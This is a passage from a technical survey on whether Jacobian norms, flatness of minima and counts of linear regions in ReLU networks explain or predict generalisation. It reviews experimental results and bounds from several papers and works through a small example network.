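| Sokolić and colleagues | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 55.69 → 62.79 (2,500) | 93.34 → 94.32 (50,000, augmented) |
| Hoffman and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 90.4 → 91.3 (300) | 98.9 → 99.0 (60,000) |
| Hoffman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 26.6 → 30.0 (300) | 76.8 → 75.4 (50,000) |

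The Jacobian penalty helps most when labelled images are scarce. On MNIST and LaRED, Sokolić and colleagues compared it with tuned weight decay, so the gains there are measured against a regularised network. In another experiment, a four-layer fully connected network did as well with 20,000 MNIST images and the Jacobian penalty as with 50,000 images and weight decay.

Varga and colleagues found similar gains when they added the penalty to weight decay. With 200 training images per class, accuracy rose from 55.63% to 59.24% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.56% to 52.49% on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images per class, it rose from 44.62% to 50.76%. They used no data augmentation, and they tuned the penalty on 10,000 labelled validation images, five times as many as the 2,000 they trained on for CIFAR-10. Someone with only 2,000 labels could not have tuned it as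 well.

Data augmentation seems to provide much of the same benefit as penalising the Jacobian norm. When Sokolić and colleagues trained a ResNet on ImageNet without augmentation, the penalty cut the generalisation gap from 61.5 to 23.8 points. Most of this reduction came from a fall in training accuracy, from 89.8% to 59.5%, though test accuracy also rose from 28.3% to 35.7%. With augmentation, the penalty raised test accuracy only from 46.75% to 47.51%.

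The full CIFAR-10 experiment of Hoffman and colleagues is the clearest case in which a smaller norm did not help:

| Regularisation | Logit Jacobian norm on test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 184.2 | 80.7% |
| None | 115.1 | 76.8% |
| Weight decay | 29.4 | 77.8% |
| Jacobian penalty | 4.0 | 75.4% |

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the highest accuracy and the largest norm, while the Jacobian penalty gave the lowest accuracy and the smallest norm. Hoffman and colleagues reused the penalty strength from their MNIST experiments without retuning it, so a weaker penalty might not have reduced accuracy. The choice of penalty strength would not explain the dropout result, but the scale of the logits might, because this norm grows with that scale.

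### Whether lower sensitivity causes the gains

A penalty on the logit Jacobian also discourages large logits, so it makes the network less confident. Comparing it with a penalty that acts directly on overconfident probabilities and ignores the input gradient helps show how much confidence alone matters. Varga and colleagues made this comparison with 200 images per class. On CIFAR-10, the confidence penalty raised accuracy from 55.63% to 58.30%, about three quarters of the Jacobian penalty's gain. On CIFAR-100, it achieved about half of the Jacobian penalty's gain. These shares are rough, because the standard deviations between runs were between 0.65 and 3 points. On MNIST, combining the two penalties worked better than using either alone, which suggests that their effects are not identical.

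In a regression experiment, which involves no softmax, Varga and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x). Compared with no penalty, the best penalty strength cut the test error by a factor of ten, while the strongest they tried made it about 120 times larger. Lowering sensitivity therefore helps only up to a point, because the true curve has slopes that the network must reproduce.

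In this experiment, the penalty acted at only 100 points, but the learned curve became smoother everywhere. Ordinary training with the penalty did not find a curve that was flat at every training point and jumped in between, like the function with spikes that breaks the average-Jacobian bound. The network was able to represent such a curve. When Varga and colleagues gave each training point a near-duplicate with the same target value, it learned a curve with a small plateau at every pair.

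### Robustness to noise and attack

The case for the penalty is stronger for disturbed inputs. In an adversarial attack, someone makes a small change to an image, chosen to cause a mistake. Wu and Li show why a small Jacobian limits the damage. To first order, a change of length ε can raise the cross-entropy by at most √2 ε‖J‖, where J is the logit Jacobian. This bound can be loose. At (2, 1) in the small network, with ε = 0.1, it is 0.35, but the largest first-order increase is 0.034 if the first class is the true one. Like the noise formula, the argument holds only for small changes.

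Hoffman and colleagues found that on MNIST the Jacobian penalty preserved accuracy under random pixel noise better than weight decay or dropout. Against attacks, it did better than adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. The setup gave the penalty an advantage in that comparison, because the training attacks moved each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one of the test attacks could move it by 0.125. On ImageNet, with one run per setting, the penalty helped against attacks but made no visible difference under random noise.

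The Jacobian penalty helped less when the test images came from a different source. Networks trained on MNIST correctly classified 80.4% of the digits in USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The Jacobian penalty raised this to 81.3%, dropout to 81.9% and weight decay to 83.3%.

In 2025, Tsyganov and colleagues compared four Jacobian norms as penalties for training a wide residual network. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 75.5% without a penalty, 75.7% with the Frobenius or spectral norm, and 75.8% with the infinity norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. These differences are negligible, given standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points over three runs. The team reports better clean accuracy with the two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of the longest row. Their Jacobian has one row per input value instead of one per output, so this norm penalises only the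 input value that affects the logits most.

The differences were larger under attack. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under a two-step gradient attack was 20.2% without a penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius norm, 20.0% with the spectral norm, 19.7% with the infinity norm and 23.4% with the two-to-infinity norm. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the same attack was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm. A two-step attack is weak, so stronger attacks might reduce these gains.

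### A good penalty need not be a good predictor

A penalty only has to help in one particular setting, but lower values of a predictor have to go with smaller generalisation gaps across many networks that differ in other ways. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difference with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay often improves test accuracy, but the sum is an unreliable complexity measure. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the sum without changing the function.

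Cheng and colleagues expect a good predictor to be a promising penalty in general, but not the best one in every setting. A penalty can fail for reasons that have little to do with how well the measure predicts generalisation. It may be so strong that the network no longer fits its training data. It may lower the norm by shrinking the logits, as in the step on the small network above. Or it may produce networks unlike any that ordinary training produces. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Hoffman and colleagues, the penalty cut the norm to about a thirtieth of its usual value, and a correlation found among ordinary networks may not hold at norms that low.

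Most of the penalty experiments also lower a different quantity from the one Novak and colleagues correlated with the generalisation gap. They penalise the logit Jacobian on training images, while Novak and colleagues measured the probability Jacobian on test images. If the probability norm mainly reflects how many test images a network is unsure about, it could predict the gap well even if lowering it did not improve generalisation.

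### Flat minima and the first layer

Ordinary training has no Jacobian penalty, but it can still limit the norm through the curvature of the training loss. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

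The connection to the input runs through the first layer. Let z = Wx be the sums in that layer, and let δ be the vector of derivatives of one output with respect to z. By the chain rule, the derivatives of that output are

with respect to W: δxᵀ, and with respect to x: Wᵀδ.

The derivatives of the output with respect to W and x both contain the same backpropagated signal δ. If changes to W barely affect the output and x is not close to zero, δ must be small. Changes to x then barely affect the output either, unless W is large.

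To turn this into a statement about flatness, take half the mean squared error as the loss and suppose that the network fits every training example exactly. The trace of the Hessian, tr(H), is then the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with respect to all the weights. Since the first layer contributes only part of this,

mean of ‖J(x)‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² · tr(H) / (smallest ‖x‖²),

where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. The left-hand side is the geometric complexity that Munn and colleagues use in their bound. In the small network, with (2, 1) as the only training example, the first layer contributes 15 to the trace. With ‖W₁‖² = 3 and ‖x‖² = 5, this part alone gives a limit of 9, compared with a true value of 6.

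Gradient descent favours flat minima because it is unstable at sharp ones. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. When h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum with curvature above 20 in any direction. A higher learning rate lowers this limit and, through the first layer, the limit on geometric complexity.

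Adding noise to the training inputs lowers geometric complexity more directly. With the same squared-error loss, adding small independent noise of variance ε to each input coordinate increases the expected loss by about (ε/2)‖J‖². This term is the Jacobian penalty with λ = ε.

A bound by Ma and Ying (2021) connects the stability of stochastic gradient descent to how smoothly the network responds to its input. In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) describe this link as rigorous but limited to critical points of the squared-error loss. They want a link that holds throughout training and for cross-entropy.

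### Curvature and the Jacobian during training

MacDonald and colleagues start from the part of the Hessian that usually accounts for its largest eigenvalues. This part combines the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs with the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The derivative with respect to any layer's weights contains the Jacobian of all the layers after it. They therefore propose that, under certain conditions, a larger input-output Jacobian makes the loss sharper and a fall in sharpness makes the Jacobian smaller. They present this as a hypothesis supported by experiments, not as a proven result.

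The Jacobian norm grows during training because the network has to fit examples with different targets. Somewhere between two such examples, its slope must be at least the distance between the targets divided by the distance between the inputs. A high learning rate can restrain this growth but not prevent it. MacDonald and colleagues tested this idea with label smoothing, which moves the target probabilities of different classes closer together. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, stronger smoothing led to less growth in both the Jacobian norm and the sharpness.

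They also prove a generalisation bound. Suppose that, with high probability, every possible input lies within a distance r of some training example. If the network f agrees with the true function f* on all n training examples, then

mean of ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖ ≤ r · [ L* + max over training examples of (‖J(xᵢ)‖ + Vᵢ) ],

where L* is the largest rate at which f* changes, ‖J(xᵢ)‖ is a spectral norm and Vᵢ is the most that the Jacobian varies within a distance r of xᵢ. The reasoning is short. The two functions agree at the nearest training example, and over a distance r they can drift apart by no more than r times the sum of their steepest slopes. The term Vᵢ rules out functions that are flat at the training points and have spikes nearby.

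The bound is again weak for high-dimensional data. For inputs spread evenly over a cube of side 1, with 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, MacDonald and colleagues' formula gives r = 0.04 in two dimensions but 1.6 in ten, about half the cube's longest diagonal. Halving r in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many examples. They do not evaluate the bound for a real network, and they know of no method for measuring Vᵢ.

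The experiments compare the Jacobian norm and sharpness with the gap between training and test loss, mostly for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates generally gave flatter minima, smaller Jacobian norms and smaller gaps. But the plotted Jacobian norms in this comparison differ by only one or two per cent, while the gaps range from about 0.8 to 1.6, so the norm probably does not explain the whole effect.

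The comparison of regularisation methods covers a wider range of norms. Label smoothing, data augmentation, mixup (which trains on blends of two images) and sharpness-aware minimisation (which trains the weights to tolerate small changes) all lowered the Jacobian norm, at least at moderate strengths. Only sharpness-aware minimisation also lowered the sharpness. For every method, the generalisation gap followed the Jacobian norm more closely than the sharpness, although the relationship weakened when mixup or data augmentation was strong. MacDonald and colleagues attribute this to measuring the norm on the original images, which make up less of the training data at those strengths.

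### Where the link fails

Flatness alone cannot bound the Jacobian. For a single linear layer f(x) = Wx with a squared-error loss, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, but the Jacobian is W, which can be arbitrarily large without changing the sharpness. This is why the inequality for the first layer has to include ‖W₁‖.

Sharpness can also change while the function stays the same. Multiplying W₁ in the small network by ten and dividing W₂ by ten leaves the Jacobian unchanged at every input, but it makes the loss much more sensitive to changes in W₂, because the hidden-unit outputs that W₂ multiplies are now ten times as large. A network can therefore be at a sharp minimum and still generalise well.

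With cross-entropy, sharpness can even fall as the Jacobian norm rises. The curvature of this loss with respect to the logits is the softmax matrix diag σ − σσᵀ, which is almost zero for confident predictions. Multiplying the last layer of the small network by ten makes the logit Jacobian at (2, 1) ten times larger, but shrinks the entries of this matrix from 0.105 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Similarly, the ResNet-18 that MacDonald and colleagues trained without weight decay reached a minimum with almost no sharpness but a relatively large Jacobian norm and generalisation gap. Training with weight decay led to a sharper minimum with a smaller norm and gap.

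The Jacobian norm predicted generalisation better than flatness in that case, but it failed in another. At the highest constant learning rate, larger batches lowered the ResNet-18's Jacobian norm but increased its generalisation gap. The same happened on CIFAR-100, though not with a VGG network on either dataset. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian varied more around the training images in these runs, so its value at the images understated how steep the network was nearby. They did not measure this variation.

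## Defining and counting linear regions

The Jacobian norm at an image does not measure how much the Jacobian varies around that image. In a ReLU network the Jacobian changes only at the boundaries between linear regions, so the number of regions is one measure of this variation. Counting regions is hard, partly because researchers define a region differently.

### Activation regions, linear regions and decision regions

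Suppose that the third unit of the small network has no effect on the output, so that the logits are max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂). The plane then has:

- six activation regions, because the three units still switch on the same three lines
- four linear regions, the quadrants, because the output does not respond when the third unit switches
- two decision regions, one for each label (where x₁ and x₂ are both negative, the logits tie)

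A network can also have more decision regions than linear regions. The network f(x) = x has a single linear region, which the line x₁ = x₂ divides into two decision regions.

Activation regions are always convex, but linear regions need not be. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that a linear region consists of one or more activation regions, so a network never has more linear regions than activation regions. The two numbers are usually close, because for almost all weights most activation regions have a distinct gradient. The main exception is where every neuron in a layer is off, because the output is constant there and many activation regions merge into one linear region.

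Stargalla and colleagues compare the six definitions of a linear region in common use on a network with two hidden layers of three units. The network computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)).

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region with positive area | 5 |
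| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex pieces with one affine map each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest open connected set with one affine map | 3 |
| Closed connected region | The same, but with closed sets | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with the same affine map, connected or not | 3 |

The network uses three affine maps, 0, −x₁ and −x₂, each on one connected area. The area for −x₂ covers an angle of 225 degrees, so it has to be split into two convex pieces. The units divide the plane more finely, into five wedges. Normally one of two particular units is on while the other is off, but on the line x₂ = 0 both are off, which creates two more activation patterns.

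The last three definitions differ for other networks. The function max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) is zero in two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These quadrants count as two open connected regions but one closed connected region, so the function has six open connected regions in total and five closed ones. Such details have caused errors. An algorithm that Wang published in 2022 was meant to count closed connected regions. Stargalla and colleagues show that it does not, though with a small change it counts open ones.

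### The largest possible number of regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs. By a theorem of Zaslavsky from 1975, n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Hyperplanes in general position reach this maximum.

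Three units in the plane can therefore give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The small network has only six because it has no biases, so its three lines all pass through the origin. A bias of −1 on the third unit would move its line to x₁ − x₂ = 1. The lines would then enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, −1), in which only the first unit is on; no input produces this pattern without the bias.

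If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every on-off pattern can occur. If there are many more units than inputs, the sum is roughly nᵈ/d!.

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) argued that deep ReLU networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of hidden units. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, strengthened the result and explained it as repeated folding. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A layer that computes |x₁| and |x₂| folds the plane along both axes, mapping all four quadrants onto one. Any boundary the next layer creates in this quadrant then appears four times in the input space.

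A one-input example shows how depth can multiply linear pieces. The function 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½) uses two units. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then returns to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Ten such layers have 20 units and produce 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1. A single hidden layer of 20 units produces at most 21 pieces on the whole line.

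For L layers of width n and d inputs, with n at least d, Montúfar and colleagues prove that the maximum is at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)],

where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. With two inputs and five layers of ten units, this is about 22 million. An upper bound from Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, gives about 551 million for the same network. A single layer of 50 units can have only 1,276 regions.

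Depth loses this advantage when the input has many dimensions. Serra and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, a single layer can have more regions than the same units split into several layers of equal width. The single layer can reach all 2ⁿ on/off patterns of its n units. In a deep network, the later layers receive a constant input wherever the whole first layer is off, so they cannot divide that area. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for networks with up to 784 hidden units, splitting the units into equal layers lowers the maximum number of regions.

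### The typical number of regions

Few networks come near these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network with folded layers that produces a sawtooth, and most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that small enough changes to the weights preserve every region, so networks with very many regions have a nonzero probability, though they acknowledge that it may be tiny.

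Hanin and Rolnick therefore studied the expected number for random weights and biases. For a network with N hidden units, d inputs and one output, they prove that

expected number of activation regions in a cube ≤ volume of the cube × (TN)ᵈ/d!

if N is at least d and the cube is not too small. If N is smaller than d, 2ᴺ replaces (TN)ᵈ/d!. Depth does not appear in the formula. It can enter only through the constant T, which depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly the biases cluster. In a network whose layers all have the same width, with the usual initial weights, the limit on steepness depends only on depth divided by width.

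Along a line through the input space, a new piece begins wherever some unit's weighted sum, before the bias, crosses the level at which that unit switches. A unit adds many pieces only if its sum crosses that level many times. This requires either steep slopes, so that the sum swings widely, or a switching level that falls within the narrow range of small swings. Random weights rarely produce either, so each unit adds only a few pieces on average, regardless of its layer.

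Hanin and Rolnick also argue informally that the average total number of regions is about Nᵈ/d!, the value for a single layer. The network with two inputs and five layers of ten units would then have about 1,250 regions on average, although 22 million or more are possible. In their experiments, networks started training with close to the predicted number. For example, a network with three layers of 32 units started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions in the plane. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that some of the experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

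The theorem covers trained networks only if their slopes and biases remain within suitable limits, which is not guaranteed. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions during training too. On MNIST, the number dropped slightly at first and then recovered. Even when networks had to memorise random labels, the number stayed within a small factor of its starting value.

For whole images, the theorem is not very informative. With 784 inputs, 1,000 units and T = 1, it allows about 10⁴²¹ regions in a cube of side 1, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) activation patterns that 1,000 units can have. The theory is informative mainly along lines and planes, where researchers can also count the regions.

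Hanin and Rolnick also studied how close a typical input is to a boundary. For a ReLU network, the distance is the smallest value over all units of

|weighted sum, including the bias| / length of the sum's gradient.

At (2, 1) in the small network, the third unit has the smallest value, 1/√2, or the 0.707 found earlier. For random networks, the average distance is at least a constant divided by N. In experiments on MNIST, this average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training.

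### Why exact counting is hard

The number of regions in the whole input space is hard to compute in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues prove several results, which depend on the number of hidden layers:

- **One hidden layer.** A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a network has more than one region, under all six definitions. Finding the exact number is #P-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method would also count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.
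- **Two or more hidden layers.** Under the last four definitions in the table, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. (For the two kinds of activation region, the answer is yes whenever the first layer has a nonzero weight.)
- **Three or more hidden layers.** Even a rough estimate is hard under the same four definitions. If R is the true number and n the number of inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return a value between R/2ⁿ and R, unless P = NP. A somewhat weaker result holds for two hidden layers.

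The proofs for deeper networks turn a logical formula into a network. Each input stands for one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The network outputs zero everywhere except close to the combinations of values that make the formula true. If no combination makes it true, the output is zero everywhere, so there is only one region. Deciding whether the network has more than one region therefore decides whether the formula can be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

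These networks are artificial, and the results do not show that trained networks are equally hard. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that faster algorithms might exist for trained networks, because these seem to have fewer regions.

### Exact counts for small networks and slices

Serra and colleagues developed the first method for counting regions exactly, using mixed-integer programming. This technique solves systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the usual encoding of a ReLU, the weighted sum s is written as p − q, where p and q are at least 0. A variable a, which is either 0 or 1, then imposes the constraints

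p ≤ Ma and q ≤ M(1 − a),

where M is larger than any value that s or −s can take. If a is 1, then q must be 0 and the unit outputs p = s. If a is 0, then p must be 0 and so is the output. Apart from ties at s = 0, each combination of these variables that some input satisfies is an activation pattern, so a solver can count regions by listing the combinations.

Serra and colleagues used the method on MNIST networks with 22 hidden units in two layers. Such a network has at most 2²² (about four million) patterns. Other algorithms start in one region and move across its boundaries to find its neighbours. None of these methods can list all the regions of a network with thousands of units if the number of regions is anywhere near the maximum.

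Restricting the count to a line or a plane makes it much easier. Hanin and Rolnick keep a list of pieces, each with its own linear functions, and add the units one at a time from the first layer to the last. For each piece, they check the sign of the new unit's pre-activation at the piece's corners. If the signs differ, the unit cuts the piece in two.

For example, the line from (2, 1) to (−1, −2) in the small network consists of the points (2 − 3t, 1 − 3t) for t from 0 to 1. The first unit switches at t = 2/3 and the second at t = 1/3. The third never switches, because its sum is always 1, so the line has three pieces. Adding a unit in a second layer whose sum is the output of unit 1 plus the output of unit 2, minus 1.5, increases this to four. On the first piece the new unit's sum is 1.5 − 6t, which is positive at t = 0 and negative at t = 1/3, so the unit cuts the piece at t = 0.25. On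 the other two pieces the sum is negative at both ends, so the unit does not cut them.

The same method works in a plane, where the pieces are polygons. For an MNIST network with three layers of 64 units, Hanin and Rolnick found tens of thousands of regions in a square around three images. SplineCam, an algorithm by Humayun and colleagues, also computes every region in a bounded part of a two-dimensional slice. The results are exact for the chosen slice, but a plane through three images consists mostly of blends of those images, which may look nothing like real data.

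### The transition count

To measure regions near real images in thousands of networks, Novak and colleagues counted transitions along a path, estimating the number by sampling. They shifted a test image horizontally, one pixel at a time, until it returned to its original position, which takes 28 shifts for an MNIST digit. Straight lines between successive images formed a closed path. Real images often differ by small shifts, so this path stays closer to the data than a random line would.

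The calculation takes k equally spaced points z₀, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁ on this path. Let c(z) be the activation pattern at z, written as a list of zeros and ones. The transition count for the image x is then

t(x) = Σᵢ ‖c(zᵢ) − c(zᵢ₊₁)‖₁,

where the point after the last is z₀ again, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Each term is the number of units that differ between two neighbouring points. Novak and colleagues average t(x) over test images and, as with the Jacobian norm, need no labels. They extend the method to other activations. ReLU6 has three linear pieces, so its units have the codes 0, 1 and 2, while for tanh they treat zero as a boundary.

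A circle around the origin crosses each of the small network's three lines twice, so its transition count is six. Anticlockwise from just above the positive x₁ axis, the patterns are 111, 110, 010, 000, 001 and 101, and then 111 again. The count equals the number of linear regions in the whole plane, because every region of a network without biases is a cone with its tip at the origin, and a circle around the origin passes through all of them.

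The transition count depends on the path. A circle of radius 0.5 around (2, 1) crosses no boundary, so its count is zero. A path that goes back and forth between two regions many times has a high count, even though it visits only two. The count therefore measures how dense the boundaries are along a path, not how many regions the network has.

Sampling can only lower the count. If two different units switch between neighbouring samples, the formula still counts both, but if one unit switches on and off again between them, it misses both switches. For example, if the small network had a fourth unit that was on only where x₁ is greater than 0.99, that unit would be on for an arc of about 16 degrees on a circle of radius 1, and the true count would be eight. Twelve samples at 10, 40, 70 degrees and so on would all miss this arc and give six. Novak and colleagues sampled 2²⁰ points, or about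 37,000 per shift for an MNIST digit, so they would miss only very narrow regions.

A more basic limitation is that every transition counts equally, however little the Jacobian changes. Novak and colleagues considered adding up the sizes of the changes instead, which would measure the curvature of the function, but this takes a lot of computation on a densely sampled path. For the small network, the change in the logit Jacobian has Frobenius norm 1 at four of the crossings on the circle around the origin and √2 at the other two. The total is 6.83, which grows with the scale of the logits, while the transition count does not.

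In random networks, the expected number of region boundaries along a line grows in proportion to the number of units, so differences in the count between networks of different sizes may mostly reflect size. Experiments are needed to test whether the count still predicts generalisation.

### Local complexity

The count for a given set of weights can also change when the weights change slightly. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, average over such changes by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries between regions. They then measure the expected amount of boundary in a small ball around an input, divided by the ball's volume. For two-dimensional inputs, this is the expected length of boundary per unit area. Local complexity is the average of this density over the data.

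It is not necessary to find any boundaries to compute it. Patel and Montúfar show that

local complexity ≈ sum over hidden units of the mean of ‖∇z‖ ρ(z),

where z is the unit's sum before the bias, ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input and ρ is the probability density of the noisy switching level. The mean is over inputs and noise, and it leaves out inputs at which the unit cannot affect the output because no path of active units connects them. A unit therefore contributes most when its sum is steep and close to the switching level.

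The definition requires a single output, which for the small network can be the difference between the two logits. With σ = 0.5, the density is 0.26 at (2, 1), 1.15 at (1.5, 1.5), where the third unit switches, and 0.0006 at (4, 2), which is far from every boundary.

The density depends on σ and, like sharpness, on how the weights represent the function. Multiplying the first layer by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves the function unchanged, but the same noise then moves the boundaries only a tenth as far, and the density at (2, 1) drops almost to zero.

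Patel and Montúfar relate local complexity to total variation, which they define as the mean length of the output's gradient over the data. For a network with one output, this is the mean norm of the logit Jacobian. Their theorem implies that

total variation ≤ (C / Lc) × (local complexity + correction terms),

where L is the number of layers and c is a constant that depends on the noise. C is a limit on how strongly the part of the network after any given layer can amplify a change. The correction terms account for units that are far from switching or cannot affect the output.

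Few boundaries near the data therefore mean a small Jacobian there, but only if C is not too large. Multiplying the last layer by ten does not change local complexity, but it makes both total variation and C ten times larger, so the bound still holds. C is a worst-case value over all inputs, so in a deep network it may be far larger than the values near the data.

A second theorem concerns the rank of the learned representations. At a given input, the rank of the Jacobian of one layer's sums with respect to the input is the number of independent directions in which those sums can move when the input changes slightly. Patel and Montúfar call the average of this rank over the data the local rank. They aim to show that networks with a low local rank also have a low local complexity.

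The inequality they print for this cannot be right, because its limit contains the number of inputs but, in the version for exact ranks, not the width of the network. Suppose that 100 hidden units all compute x₁ from an input with two coordinates. The local rank is 1, yet the noise spreads the units' boundaries into 100 separate lines, so local complexity grows with the width. The same line of reasoning does give a correct version,

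local complexity ≤ S/(σ√(2π)) × Σₗ √(nₗrₗ),

where nₗ is the width of hidden layer l, rₗ its local rank and S the largest spectral norm of any of these layers' Jacobians. For a fixed width and a fixed S, a lower rank does then force a lower limit on local complexity.

In the other direction, Patel and Montúfar bound approximate ranks, which count only singular values of at least some small ε. The sum of these ranks over the layers is at most the local complexity plus correction terms, all divided by cε². A network with few boundaries near its data can therefore respond strongly in only a few directions. The bound is loose when ε is small, since halving ε quadruples it.

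Patel and Montúfar also bound local complexity by the size of the weights, and in their experiments, networks trained with stronger weight decay usually had lower local complexity. None of these theorems bounds the generalisation gap, and Patel and Montúfar leave such a bound to future work.

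## Evidence on region counts and generalisation

Novak and colleagues measured the transition count alongside the Jacobian norm. In the paired comparisons described earlier, the count usually rose and fell with the generalisation gap. True labels, data augmentation and the use of ReLU instead of HardSigmoid units each lowered both. The exception was the comparison of optimisers, where small batches reduced the gap without lowering the count.

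The ReLU result may be partly due to how linear regions are counted. A HardSigmoid unit has three linear pieces and switches between them at two input values, while a ReLU switches at only one. A HardSigmoid network can therefore have a higher count even if its weighted sums vary no more than those of a ReLU network.

The relationship did not hold across the thousands of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks of different sizes. Novak and colleagues explain that the count depends strongly on the number of units. They again give only plots, so the size of the failure is unclear.

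### Dividing by the number of units

An obvious remedy is to divide the count by the number of units. Novak and colleagues do not report this ratio, but using it would not change their paired comparisons, because both networks in a pair have the same number of units.

The ratio may work better than the raw count because dividing by n corrects for the smaller effect of each switch in a wide network. An example is a network with one hidden layer of n units, one output and random weights, where the outgoing weights have variance 1/n to keep the typical output size the same at every width. When a unit switches, the gradient of the output changes by the unit's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. The squared length of this change is proportional to 1/n on average. The number of switches along a path is proportional to n, so the sum of the squared changes does not depend on the width.

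But dividing by the number of units can also remove all the information. In the small network, a circle around the origin gives six transitions for three units, or two per unit. Every network with one hidden layer and no biases has this same ratio, whatever its weights and however well it generalises, because each unit's boundary passes through the origin and cuts the circle twice.

The ratio can vary in deeper networks and on other paths, but units that never switch distort it. Adding 100 such units to a 100-unit network halves the ratio, even if their outgoing weights are zero, so the function stays the same. Only an experiment across networks of different sizes could show whether the ratio predicts the generalisation gap.

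### Region size in networks with similar accuracy

Networks can also be compared by the size of the linear regions around real images. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) compares plain networks with networks that used batch normalisation or dropout. All were fully connected, with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, and were trained on MNIST.

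They described the region around a test image by 4,640 linear inequalities, one for each hidden unit and two for each pixel's permitted range. For each of the ten classes, they then found the input in the region that the network gave the highest probability of belonging to that class. The distance from the test image to the farthest of these ten inputs is a rough measure of the region's length. The table gives averages over 1,000 test images.

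| Learning rate | Network | Test accuracy | Length of region | Classes predicted within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Plain | 97.8% | 26.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | Batch normalisation | 97.9% | 14.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | Dropout | 97.5% | 25.28 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | Plain | 98.0% | 23.81 | 8.8 |
| 0.0001 | Batch normalisation | 98.3% | 7.61 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | Dropout | 98.2% | 25.41 | 1.0 |

At the lower learning rate, the regions of the batch-normalised network were less than a third as long as those of the dropout network, but the two accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. The network with the shortest regions was the most accurate. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, region length also fell with batch normalisation, from 27.08 to 20.85, while accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.1%. These results count against a simple rule that larger regions near the data mean better generalisation. Zhang and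 Wu stopped training early and report only test accuracy, so the results do not directly test the generalisation gap.

Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so opposite corners of the input space are 56 apart, and a region of length 26 spans almost half that distance. Yet Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest that, with 3,072 hidden units, the nearest boundary is typically less than 0.001 from an input. A region can therefore be very long in some directions and extremely thin in others. It can also contain inputs of many predicted classes, as in the plain network trained at the lower learning rate.

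### Regions during training

Training changes where the boundaries between linear regions lie. Novak and colleagues plotted these boundaries for the last hidden layer of a 15-layer MNIST network, on a plane through three training images. After training, the boundaries were much less evenly spread, and few lay near the three images.

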